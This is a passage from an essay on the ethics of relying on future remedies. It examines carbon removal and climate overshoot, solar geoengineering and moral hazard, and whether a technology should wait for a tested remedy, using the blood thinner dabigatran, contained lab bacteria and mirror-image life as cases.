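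New and regrowing forests remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5 per cent of what people emit. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1.8 to 2.6 billion for 2014 to 2023, and says the true figure is probably lower than these estimates because the models leave out natural disturbances. Newer methods removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025, roughly a thousandth as much. Nearly three-quarters of that was biochar, a kind of charcoal that people add to soil. Much of it was made from wood, so trees had taken the carbon out of the air in earlier years.

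BECCS accounted for about half a million tonnes, all at three American plants. The one in Illinois stopped injecting carbon dioxide for almost a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir.

To reach 3.5 billion tonnes by 2050, the newer methods would have to grow about 1,700-fold, or roughly 35 per cent a year for 25 years. That is close to their average growth since 2020, so the target is conceivable, but few industries have grown so fast for so long. The scenarios also need faster growth at the start. They include about 70 million tonnes of removal by newer methods in 2030, while plants now running or under construction would have a capacity of 8.4 million tonnes, according to the *Executive summary* of the same carbon removal report (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). In recent years companies have built only about 20 per cent of the capacity they planned.

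It is also unclear who will pay. Most methods could cost more than $200 a tonne, well above current carbon prices. Governments have pledged about 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year by 2050, 5.2 billion less than required in the scenarios with the fastest emissions cuts. Microsoft alone has bought 82 per cent of the credits for newer methods, and it has recently adjusted the pace of its buying.

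Even a modest shortfall could delay net zero by decades. A preprint, *The climate implications of failing to manage carbon*, tests this on an older set of 1.5°C scenarios with little or no overshoot. The median date of net zero slips from 2050 to 2053 if 10 per cent of the planned carbon removal and fossil-fuel carbon capture is never delivered, and to 2092 if the shortfall is 30 per cent.

### The charge that removal is an unjust gamble

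Anderson and Peters called the reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They doubted that BECCS would work at the scale in the models. Only one large demonstration plant existed in 2016, and two decades of research had not shown that power stations could capture carbon affordably, even from coal and gas. The scenarios also needed crops covering one to two times the area of India.

Anderson and Peters thought that if removal works as planned, delaying some emissions cuts would lead to only a small and temporary overshoot. If people delay the cuts and removal then fails, the world could be heading for about 4°C of warming. Poor communities that have emitted little and cannot easily protect themselves would suffer most. This is why Anderson and Peters refused to call removal an insurance policy. A householder with fire insurance has a contract with a company that can pay, but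 someone who emits more now because removal may come later has no such contract, and may learn that removal has failed only when it is needed.

Anderson and Peters supported research on removal and perhaps its deployment, but thought governments should plan their emissions cuts on the premise that it will not work at scale. Other researchers objected in a reply in *Science*, *The promise of negative emissions*, that the word "gamble" could push useful technologies aside. They compared removal to a life preserver, which a rescuer should throw even though it may not save the swimmer. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal is more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent and telling him we may be able to save him with something nobody has developed yet.

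The life preserver analogy is about someone already in the water, while the torrent analogy is about whether to jump in. In 2016 both sides could still think the world had a choice about whether to depend on later carbon removal, at least for a limit of 2°C.

Parts of the charge have weakened since then. JPI Climate reports that solar and wind power have grown so quickly that the highest warming scenarios are now less plausible, so if removal failed, the world would probably end up less hot than Anderson and Peters feared. Modellers also now rely on a wider range of removal methods. But people in the future would still suffer most of the harm from a failure, and the newer methods still operate on a tiny scale.

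### Why removal may not buy time

Shue (2017), in *Climate dreaming*, agreed that removal might fail and that the gamble would be unfair even if removal succeeded, as with the revolver at the sleeper's head. He also doubted that removal would work on a large enough scale, citing an estimate that capturing about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air would take energy equal to 29 per cent of the world's total use in 2013. The share is smaller in the newer scenarios. With a ten-year delay, all capture and removal takes a median of 5.4 per cent of energy in 2100, though it takes 17 per cent in one model.

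Shue also objected to the common claim that removal would "buy time" by letting people cut emissions more slowly now and take out the excess later. Even if removal worked, he argued, some effects of the excess would remain after it had gone. If an ice sheet has started an unstoppable collapse, taking carbon dioxide out of the air decades later will not rebuild it. Scientists call the level at which such a change becomes self-sustaining a tipping point.

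*Climate dreaming* counts an effect as irreversible even if nature would eventually undo it, provided that nobody would benefit for centuries. For example, a woman whose farm is under the sea gains nothing if the water recedes in the year 5000.

Lenzi answered in a note to a later article, *On the Permissibility (Or Otherwise) of Negative Emissions*, that much depends on where the tipping points are. Suppose fast cuts would hold peak warming to 1.75°C and ten years of delay would raise it to 1.9°C. The delay would make the difference only for systems that tip between those temperatures, because systems that tip at lower temperatures would be lost either way and those that tip only at higher ones would survive either way. If no system tips in that range, later removal does buy time, at least as far as tipping points are concerned.

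Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, so this reply shows only that Shue's conclusion may be false, not that it is safe to act as if it were. Each extra tenth of a degree could cross a threshold, and removal cannot reduce that risk during the years when the temperature is still too high.

### What comes back when the temperature falls

Average temperature should respond to removal, but slowly. The central estimate of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, is that a thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C therefore requires removing about 220 billion tonnes more than people emit over the same period. At today's rate of removal, that would take a century even with no emissions. Cutting methane, which breaks down within a couple of decades, would help. In the scenarios with the fastest cuts, the temperature falls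 by 0.24 to 0.37°C between its peak and 2100.

Bourban's *Overshoot and Recover?* cites findings that emitting carbon dioxide raises the amount in the air slightly more than removing the same quantity lowers it, and that the difference grows with the quantity. So people who emit an extra tonne and plan to cancel it later need to remove more than a tonne.

Most published temperature paths are medians, so warming has an even chance of being worse than they show. Thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could push the peak higher and keep releasing carbon after it. Protecting people against this might take several hundred billion tonnes of spare removal capacity, which the available land, energy and money may not allow. So even if the planned removal arrived on time, nobody can be confident that the temperature would fall as quickly as the scenarios suggest.

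Many other effects would not reverse along with the temperature. Extreme heat should become less frequent fairly soon, but extinct species would not return. Seas would keep rising for centuries because the deep ocean and the ice sheets respond slowly, and each century spent above 1.5°C may add about 40 centimetres to sea level by 2300. Some regions could end up wetter or drier than they were at the same global temperature while the planet was warming.

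Climate systems differ in how long they can stay past a threshold before they tip. In a review, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) find that systems that respond quickly, such as warm-water coral reefs, are especially vulnerable to overshoot. Polar ice sheets respond slowly, so they may be less sensitive to a short overshoot. A slow system can pass its threshold without tipping if the temperature falls again soon enough. Shue's abstract refers to "the passing of tipping points in the interim", as though briefly passing a threshold were enough to tip a system, but for slow systems it may not be. Local damage, such as deforestation in the Amazon or pollution and overfishing on a reef, can also lower the temperature at which a system tips.

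Removal is therefore a partial remedy. It could shorten the period of extreme heat and might save some ice, but it would come too late for many reefs, and sea levels would stay higher. This supports Shue's view that later removal cannot replace early cuts. People would still have a reason to bring the temperature down as soon as they can, since the length of an overshoot affects what they lose.

### Added to cuts or in place of them

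Lenzi argued that carbon removal can be a valuable way to limit climate change or an unjust gamble against the future, depending mainly on how far people put off cutting emissions. A government makes later people safer if it plants forests while also cutting emissions as fast as it can, but it exposes them to a new danger if it builds a gas plant because somebody may remove the plant's emissions in 2070.

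He also questioned Shue's claim that the gamble would be unjust even if it worked. Keeping warming to 1.5°C requires removal, and lower warming would spare poor people some of the worst harm, so refusing removal on their behalf might leave them worse off. Leaving removal out of a scenario does not end the competition for land either, because the modelled energy system may then burn even more crops to replace fossil fuels. In his later article, Lenzi described the choice between limits of 1.5°C and 2°C as a dilemma, because the lower limit means less climate damage but more risk from removal.

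Another possible defence is that a temporary overshoot could let poor countries burn more fossil fuel while they escape extreme poverty. Shue (2018) pointed out in *Mitigation gambles* that clean energy was rapidly becoming price-competitive in countries such as India, which weakens that defence. He also held that people today gain relatively little by cutting emissions less, while later generations bear all the losses.

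The present savings may be larger than he suggests. Bourban cites a comparison in which GDP was 0.5 to 4.8 per cent lower in the strictest scenarios, with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, than in scenarios that allowed it. The upper figure would be a serious loss for a poor country. But in the same comparison, the economy gained in the second half of the century from avoiding overshoot, even before counting the avoided climate damage.

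Lenzi's distinction is more persuasive than a blanket verdict, but it is hard to apply. We can't tell whether removal has replaced a cut without knowing what cuts people would have made otherwise, and the amount of removal in a plan doesn't show that. In the scenarios Gidden and colleagues compare, the countries that cut fastest also remove more in 2050 than those that delay, but much less in 2100. A plan with a lot of early removal may therefore be the safer one. A plan is a gamble when it relies on a large amount of late removal to make up for emissions people could have avoided.

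Duncan McLaren and colleagues proposed in 2019 that governments set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon. If a government promises only "net zero", nobody can tell how much it intends to cut and how much it intends to remove, and it can make up for a shortfall in cuts by promising more removal. With separate targets, it would have to admit that it had missed its target for cuts.

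### Once overshoot is unavoidable

No available path stays below 1.5°C, so most people now alive are in the swimmer's position. This changes the case for removal much as the existence of old nuclear waste changed the case for burial. Removing carbon dioxide already in the air imposes no new climate gamble on later people, although the methods have their own risks to food, water and wildlife.

As with the waste, the argument does not justify adding more. Further overshoot matters even if some is unavoidable. Delaying cuts by ten years would raise peak warming by about 0.15°C. After reaching net zero, people would also have to remove about 28 per cent more carbon dioxide by 2100 than with the fastest cuts, mostly with methods that barely exist.

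Emissions from farms and aircraft are harder to classify. They will probably go on warming the planet for decades, and even the fastest scenarios need 7 to 13 billion tonnes of removal a year to balance what is left at net zero. A government that followed Anderson and Peters strictly would assume that no removal will work at scale, so it would have no way to stop warming until it had eliminated every source. That is a strong reason to develop removal, and also to make the remaining sources as small as possible, since nobody knows how much removal there will be.

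*Overshooting 1.5°C is risky* (Rogelj, 2024) proposes treating carbon removal as a hedge, on top of the deepest possible emissions cuts. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, people will need removal to bring the temperature down, and if it is less sensitive, they will have cooled the planet more than they had to. The hedge has value only if people build the capacity before they need it, and it loses much of its value if they emit more because they have it.

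### Does the prospect of removal weaken prevention?

Insurers use the term moral hazard for the tendency of people with insurance to take less care. A shopkeeper may put off mending a lock if the insurer will replace whatever a thief takes. Some climate researchers worry that the prospect of carbon removal will make people cut emissions more slowly, which they often call mitigation deterrence. Lenzi noted that taking less care isn't always wrong. If removal were cheap, safe and certain, people could reasonably make fewer of the most expensive cuts. The danger is that they may do the same when removal has only been promised.

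Lenzi distinguished two ways this might happen. The first is in the models, where a program that minimizes total cost will delay some cuts when removal is an option. In one comparison, excluding removal meant cutting 9.1 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide by 2030. The second is political, when leaders use the prospect of removal as an excuse. The modelling result follows from how the program is written, so it isn't evidence of how leaders behave, but it can still affect them if they treat the scenarios as advice.

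Researchers have run several experiments on the public, mostly about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it:

- Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere spent more on offsets, not less. The result was published in 2016.
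- In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues had 984 American adults read about carbon removal or something else. Reading about removal in general, BECCS or direct air capture made climate change seem less threatening, and through that it indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions.
- Talbot Andrews and colleagues published a group game in 2022 in which one player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering against a simulated disaster while the others paid for prevention. The others kept paying when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so held back from using it even when everyone would have gained.
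- Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo tested 2,284 Americans in an experiment published in 2024. Learning about solar geoengineering had no detectable effect on donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions or support for a carbon tax.

On this evidence, hearing about a possible remedy does not usually make ordinary people much less willing to prevent harm. Of the four studies, the only one that found an effect was also the only one about carbon removal, which may be a more comforting idea than dimming the sun. The game also shows that fear of moral hazard can do damage if it stops people from using something that works.

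None of the experiments tested politicians, the people who worry critics most. A minister can gain a great deal by postponing an unpopular fuel tax until after she has left office, while a participant who reads a page of text and then donates a few dollars has little to gain by changing her mind. Lenzi made a similar point about the limits of polling the public. Bourban cited a 2023 study of European Union climate policy by Alina Brad and Etienne Schneider, who found no clear case of removal displacing emissions cuts but thought that the Union had already missed important chances to prevent it. Bourban concluded that it was too soon to say whether the problem was real, but that governments should guard against it anyway, because the overshoot would be close by the time anyone could observe it.

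His reasoning is sound for safeguards that require little sacrifice, such as separate targets, but it would not justify giving up research on removal. In 2020, McLaren roughly estimated that deterrence could cause up to 1.4°C of extra warming. He added up the cuts people might skip, the planned removal that might never arrive, and side effects such as using captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil. The figure is the upper end of a preliminary calculation, so it shows that the effect could be large but does not show that it is likely.

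### Painkillers and slower cures

People who favour solar geoengineering sometimes compare it to opioids. A worker with a bad back should stop lifting heavy things and go to physiotherapy, but that takes time, and there is no point in his suffering meanwhile if a pill can help. Nearly everyone who makes this comparison adds that the pill must not replace the treatment. The philosopher Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, argued that their own reasoning leads somewhere else. It runs roughly as follows:

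1. Other things being equal, people should adopt policies that reduce costs.
2. Safe solar geoengineering would reduce the cost of warming that nobody can now avoid.
3. A slower move away from fossil fuels costs less than a faster one, as long as people can avoid the consequences of the extra emissions.

The first two premises support using geoengineering. With the third, they also support cutting emissions more slowly, since countries could then run their existing power stations for longer and retrain workers more gradually. Economic modelling supports the same conclusion. Clark quotes a 2018 study whose model "unambiguously results in higher emissions" when it includes solar geoengineering, although temperatures are lower. William Nordhaus, one of the founders of such modelling, noted in 1993 that geoengineering could reduce the cost of cutting emissions.

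Clark thinks this is why the apparent agreement that geoengineering must not "delay" cuts means so little. Some people mean only that countries must not give up on clean energy. Others mean that countries must not adopt it more slowly than they would have without geoengineering. Clark rejects using solar geoengineering alongside a slower transition, though she does not argue that nobody should ever use it.

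Clark pointed out that drug companies had promoted opioids for chronic pain as a way for people to carry on as before. The longer a patient leaves an injury untreated, the worse it gets and the more medicine he needs. Likewise, if people emit more because they can mask the warming, later generations will have more of it to mask. If those generations ever stopped masking it, the temperature would quickly rise to where it would have been without the masking. Clark warned that the present generation could serve its own interests in this way and leave later ones with a kind of addiction.

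Carbon removal is only partly like the painkiller. It removes the cause of the warming instead of masking it, so the old warming would not return if removal stopped, provided that the carbon stays in the ground and the forests do not burn. But delay still increases the amount that must be removed later. After ten years of slower cuts, people in 2100, who will not have chosen the delay, have to remove about 24 billion tonnes a year instead of 15 billion.

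## Can a remedy be tested before the technology is in use?

The main practical objection to a tested-remedy threshold is that if people can test a remedy only on a technology already in use, a ban on the technology also prevents the test. The ban could then last forever, however good the remedy might have been. For example, the threshold would have required the owners of the first coal-fired power stations to show that they could capture the carbon dioxide before they burned any coal. Engineers can capture the gas from a laboratory burner, but to find out whether the equipment works on a real chimney, they have to attach it to a working power station.

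The objection applies to some remedies much more than to others, because engineers can often test a remedy on a harmless stand-in. In an underground laboratory at Äspö in Sweden, the waste company SKB buried full-sized canisters with electric heaters inside to imitate the warmth of spent fuel. This helped engineers study how the clay and rock behave without needing a reactor. The factory's chemists could likewise make a few barrels of sludge and try to treat them. But an antidote to a drug has to work in people who are in danger from taking it, and no stand-in imitates them very well.

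### Introducing a technology as an experiment

In 1980 David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. One response is to try harder to predict the effects. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher van de Poel preferred introducing the technology gradually and learning from what happens.

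He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. By that definition, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but the disposal of its waste still is. Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone admits it, so van de Poel looked to the rules for experiments on people. He compared three codes of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted them into sixteen conditions. For the factory, the main ones would mean that:

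- the owners first learn what they can from laboratory and field tests;
- they start with a small amount of sludge and increase it only as they learn;
- they monitor the pit and the river, and are able and willing to stop;
- they avoid making the town so dependent on the factory that nobody can close it;
- a democratically legitimate body approves the plan, and the people at risk can influence it and withdraw;
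- any harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, the owners compensate the victims.

Van de Poel relied on collective approval, with extra protection for vulnerable people, and left individual consent off the list. A patient can refuse a new drug without stopping anyone else from taking it, but if everyone near a chemical plant had to agree, each neighbour would have a veto.

None of the conditions requires a tested remedy. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, says van de Poel's project aimed to end a stalemate between supporters and opponents of new technologies, who both treat the introduction of a technology as a one-off decision. If the owners must produce some sludge to learn how to treat it, van de Poel would let them produce a little under supervision. The earlier calculation also favoured a small trial over waiting, as long as the trial did little lasting harm.

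Keeping a trial small doesn't limit the harm from some technologies. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of a failure that would do 10,000 units of harm in full use. If the hazard is toxic sludge, a trial at a hundredth of the scale limits the harm to 100 units, so the expected harm is 1. If the hazard is an organism that breeds in the wild, a single escape could still do the full 10,000, and the expected harm is 100. A smaller trial may make an escape less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm an escape could do.

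People also learn little from small steps about a failure that happens only at full size. A pilot plant may run perfectly for years even though the full-sized plant has a fault that will one day make it explode, and the first explosion may be the disaster the trial was supposed to prevent. Monitoring doesn't help much either when the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos.

### A blood thinner without an antidote

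People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are more likely to have a stroke because clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. For decades, doctors gave them warfarin, which reduces clotting but increases the risk of bleeding. Patients on warfarin need frequent blood tests, and many foods and other drugs interfere with it. Dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, comes in fixed doses and doesn't require routine blood tests. Doctors could reverse warfarin with vitamin K or clotting factors, but they had no antidote to dabigatran when the FDA approved it on 19 October 2010, a date given by NEJM Journal Watch.

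Clot Connect's *Pradaxa approval* (2010) called the decision great news. When a reader asked about the missing antidote, the doctor who wrote the piece replied that he was "somewhat concerned". Nobody had published a clinically tested way to reverse the drug's effect without an antidote.

The FDA had strong evidence from a trial called RE-LY. In Connolly, Ezekowitz and colleagues (2009), in *Dabigatran versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, 18,113 patients at 951 clinics in 44 countries gave written consent and then received warfarin or one of two doses of dabigatran at random. Half of them were followed for two years or more. These are the results for warfarin and the higher dose of dabigatran, as the percentage of patients affected per year:

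| | Warfarin | Dabigatran, 150 mg twice a day |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke, or a clot elsewhere in the body | 1.69 | 1.11 |
| Stroke caused by bleeding | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Life-threatening bleeding | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| All major bleeding | 3.36 | 3.11 |
| Heart attack | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Death from any cause | 4.13 | 3.64 |

The differences in major bleeding and in deaths could be due to chance, and major bleeding in the gut was more common on dabigatran. Overall, though, patients did better on dabigatran, even without an antidote. The researchers counted any deaths from bleeding that occurred because doctors could not reverse the drug, so the case for approval did not depend on predicting a remedy.

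The antidote arrived five years later. If 100,000 people had taken warfarin for those five years instead of the higher dose of dabigatran, about 2,900 more of them would have had a stroke or a clot elsewhere, judging by the trial. The delay could have done more harm to people who found warfarin too much trouble and took nothing.

The patients also bore the risk themselves and stood to gain from it, unlike the towns downstream of the factory. But their consent meant less if they were poorly informed. In 2014 the manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, agreed to pay $650 million to settle roughly 4,000 claims that it had failed to warn people about uncontrolled bleeding, according to Associated Press' *FDA approves drug to reverse blood thinner Pradaxa* (2015). The settlement does not prove the claims. Also in 2014, the BMJ reported that the company had not given regulators analyses suggesting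 that doctors could reduce bleeding by measuring the drug in patients' blood and adjusting the dose.

The argument is weaker for some patients. The kidneys remove most dabigatran from the body, so RE-LY excluded people with severe kidney disease. The FDA approved a lower dose for some of them, although the trial had not tested that dose. Doctors treating those patients relied on calculation instead of a measured benefit.

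The antidote, idarucizumab, is an antibody fragment that binds to dabigatran and stops it working. NEJM Journal Watch reported that the FDA approved it in October 2015, after a placebo-controlled trial in healthy volunteers and early results from patients. *FDA Approves Praxbind, the First Reversal Agent for the Anticoagulant Pradaxa*, in American Health & Drug Benefits, explains that this was an accelerated approval. The agency accepted an indirect measure that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and required the company to provide more evidence later.

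*Idarucizumab for Dabigatran Reversal* (2017) tested an antidote to the blood thinner dabigatran in 503 patients who were bleeding uncontrollably or needed an urgent operation. In the typical patient, blood tests showed that the antidote completely reversed dabigatran's effect within four hours. About 19 per cent of the patients died within 90 days. Few doctors would withhold an antidote from someone bleeding to death, so the study had no comparison group and cannot show how many lives the antidote saved.

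Dabigatran partly supports the testing objection. Researchers could give healthy volunteers the drug and then the antidote, but they needed patients in danger to find out whether the antidote helped. They did not need the drug to be on sale, however. About 12,000 people took dabigatran in the RE-LY trial and, judging by the trial's rates, had about 700 major bleeds. Researchers could have tried an antidote on the patients who bled if Boehringer had had one ready. Dabigatran could therefore have met a threshold that allowed clinical trials, though this would probably have delayed its use by years and led to extra strokes.

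### Bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until researchers had better assessed the dangers or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading.

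About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to put off the most dangerous ones. They wanted sealed cabinets and filtered air, and also biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

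Nobody had a suitable strain yet. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, tried to make one by disabling the bacterium's ability to produce an ingredient of its cell wall. Without that ingredient, the cells should have burst as they grew. His group discovered only by testing an early version that some cells survived by coating themselves in a sticky sugar. Curtiss added further defects, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the resulting strain, named χ1776.

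The NIH required evidence that no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory's special conditions. Such a strict standard can be tested in bacteria. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Meeting the NIH standard at that confidence therefore takes about 300 million cells with no failures. That many bacteria fit in less than a millilitre of culture, but the designers of a repository cannot run a comparable number of trials.

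Curtiss could also do his tests before anyone added a dangerous gene. Any weakened cell that survived was only a sickly version of an ordinary laboratory bacterium. Contrary to the testing objection, the rule against risky experiments did not prevent researchers from developing the remedy, because they could separate the remedy from the hazard.

NIH scientists later tested the hazard directly in a high-containment laboratory by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By then the NIH had begun to relax its rules, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. The precautions had delayed some research, but not for very long.

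The episode went well partly because nobody relied on Curtiss's safeguard, χ1776, alone. An escaped bacterium would also have had to compete with gut microbes, and it would have faced viruses that attack bacteria, working immune systems and treatment with antibiotics.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses one form for its proteins and the opposite form for its DNA. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, which last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down. Some researchers hoped to eventually build a whole mirror bacterium.

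In December 2024, 38 scientists argued against it. Several of them had once regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, they warned that the defences that protect people from ordinary bacteria might fail against mirror ones:

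- Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells need to see, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
- The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them.
- Most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work.

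Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. But mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

Adamala and colleagues also considered remedies, such as making mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, which is the principle behind χ1776. They warned that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that once such a bacterium existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They also considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror viruses, which might protect some people or fields, but nobody could deliver them to every forest and ocean. A mirror antibiotic could therefore work in every laboratory test and still not remedy the main danger.

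This explains why their proposed condition for lifting the restraint does not mention a remedy. They thought nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not pose "extraordinary dangers". In a later statement quoted by Think Global Health, a wider group of signatories asked for research that "convincingly demonstrates" that mirror life would not pose "severe risks". The second condition is harder to meet, since a risk can be severe without being extraordinary.

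It is unclear whether anyone could satisfy either version. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules without building an organism, and they might find that immune systems respond better than expected. But they could hardly learn how mirror bacteria spread through soil without having some to study. The testing objection is strongest here, and the condition may amount to a permanent ban. A ban would be a great loss if mirror bacteria were likely to cure a common disease, but Adamala and colleagues saw only limited benefits, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

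Adamala and colleagues had answers to two reasons for doubting that an escaped mirror bacterium would be dangerous. The first is that it could not digest much of the food around it, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow on those alone. The second, raised by British scientific advisers according to the Russian-language kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, is that its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. However, it might not need special equipment for invading a host that did nothing to remove it. These answers make the danger plausible but don't show how likely it is, and nobody has observed a mirror organism.

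Van de Poel objected more generally that trying to predict a technology's effects can lead people to concentrate on thrilling but unlikely scenarios. His example was "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet, and he complained that it had distracted people from more important questions about nanotechnology. Mirror bacteria could be a similar distraction, but the warning about them is based on experiments with real mirror molecules and on what is known about ordinary bacteria, and holding back now deprives people of very little. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating mirror bacteria would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars.

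The restraint could do more harm if it spread to useful research. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, but wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Some intermediate steps are harder to classify. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, could help chemists make drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

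By late 2026 nobody had created a mirror organism, and debate had turned to how to prevent this. *Mirror Life*, from the American research organisation RAND, rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing its harms as they appear, which is close to what van de Poel recommends. RAND's strategy, published in July, holds that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. It advises the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because a ban among allies alone could start a race.

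On 28 July 2026 the US government published a policy prohibiting several kinds of research that make germs more dangerous. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, by the virologist Wain-Hobson, notes that a footnote extends the prohibition to creating mirror organisms. Three days after the policy was published, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not set out policy responses, probably because the paper was finished earlier. An American policy also cannot bind laboratories elsewhere. Scientists continued the discussion at a conference in Singapore on 28 September.

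### What a threshold has to specify

Whoever writes a threshold must first decide which harms it covers. If it covered every harm, hardly any medicine could pass, since most have some side effect that doctors cannot undo. A threshold for all fatal harms would have kept dabigatran off the market, although patients were better off with it. A threshold limited to grave harms that spread to people who have not agreed to the risk would have allowed dabigatran and stopped mirror bacteria, and it would also cover the factory's sludge.

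Regulators also need to say how far along the remedy must be. Idarucizumab had reversed the effects of the blood thinner dabigatran in healthy volunteers by 2015 and in several hundred patients by 2017, but no controlled trial has shown how many lives it saves. It could count as "tested" at either of those stages, or only after such a trial. The 3/n rule estimates the highest plausible failure rate after n successes in a row. By that rule, a treatment that has worked on 30 barrels of sludge in a row could still fail on as many as one barrel in ten. Regulators could reasonably accept that risk if the harm can be repaired, but not if it is irreversible.

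While the evidence is unclear, people can use the technology if the regulator carries the burden of proof, but not if the developer does. Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to pay for the tests, provided they can supply the remedy themselves, as reactor owners could in Sweden but not in California.

Judging a threshold takes expertise, but the experts often have an interest in the answer. Most of the people who set the terms at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some recombinant DNA work at local universities and appointed a board of ordinary residents to review it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra precautions, so these lay judges were not hostile to science. AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have met their own safety rules.

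Independent judges are still needed when the questions are clear, because people can apply the same questions and disagree about the result. In a June 2026 article, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall proposed three questions for any experiment that could do serious harm: whether it addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise those risks. They concluded that making mirror organisms fails this test. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson agreed about mirror organisms, but complained that the two had supported experiments on dangerous viruses that he thinks fail the same test.

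Whether to exempt research matters most for the testing objection. A threshold with no exemption may be impossible to meet, while one that exempts all research would allow someone to build a mirror bacterium to study it. A workable exemption would cover tests whose worst failure would be small or would affect only people who had agreed to take part. Curtiss's weakened strains, the canisters with heaters and the RE-LY trial would qualify. Studies of mirror molecules would too, but building a living mirror cell would not. Even The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, by signatories of the 2024 warning who normally oppose limits on research, treats building such a cell as an exception.

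Finally, a threshold needs review dates and a rule for what happens if the reviewers cannot agree. The 1974 pause lasted less than a year before scientists met to replace it, and the NIH revised its rules repeatedly as evidence came in. Those reviews mostly loosened the rules. Adamala and colleagues wanted regular reviews partly because restrictions might need tightening, since scientific progress may open new routes to a mirror organism that the existing ones do not block.

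### Precaution and the risks of delay

A tested-remedy threshold resembles the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a serious threat before the evidence for it is complete. Governments adopted a mild version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

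These rules mainly deal with doubt about whether a technology is dangerous, while a tested-remedy threshold deals with doubt about whether anyone can prevent or undo the harm. The threshold can therefore apply even when the danger is certain, as it is with the sludge. The restraint on mirror bacteria is precautionary, since nobody knows how dangerous they would be, and a government could adopt it without a view about remedies.

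Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Precautions have risks of their own. A regulator who delays a drug may protect patients from its side effects but let others die of the disease, and a government that refuses nuclear power may get more pollution from coal. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both the drug and the delay, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They fear new and vivid dangers more than familiar ones, and they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a benefit.

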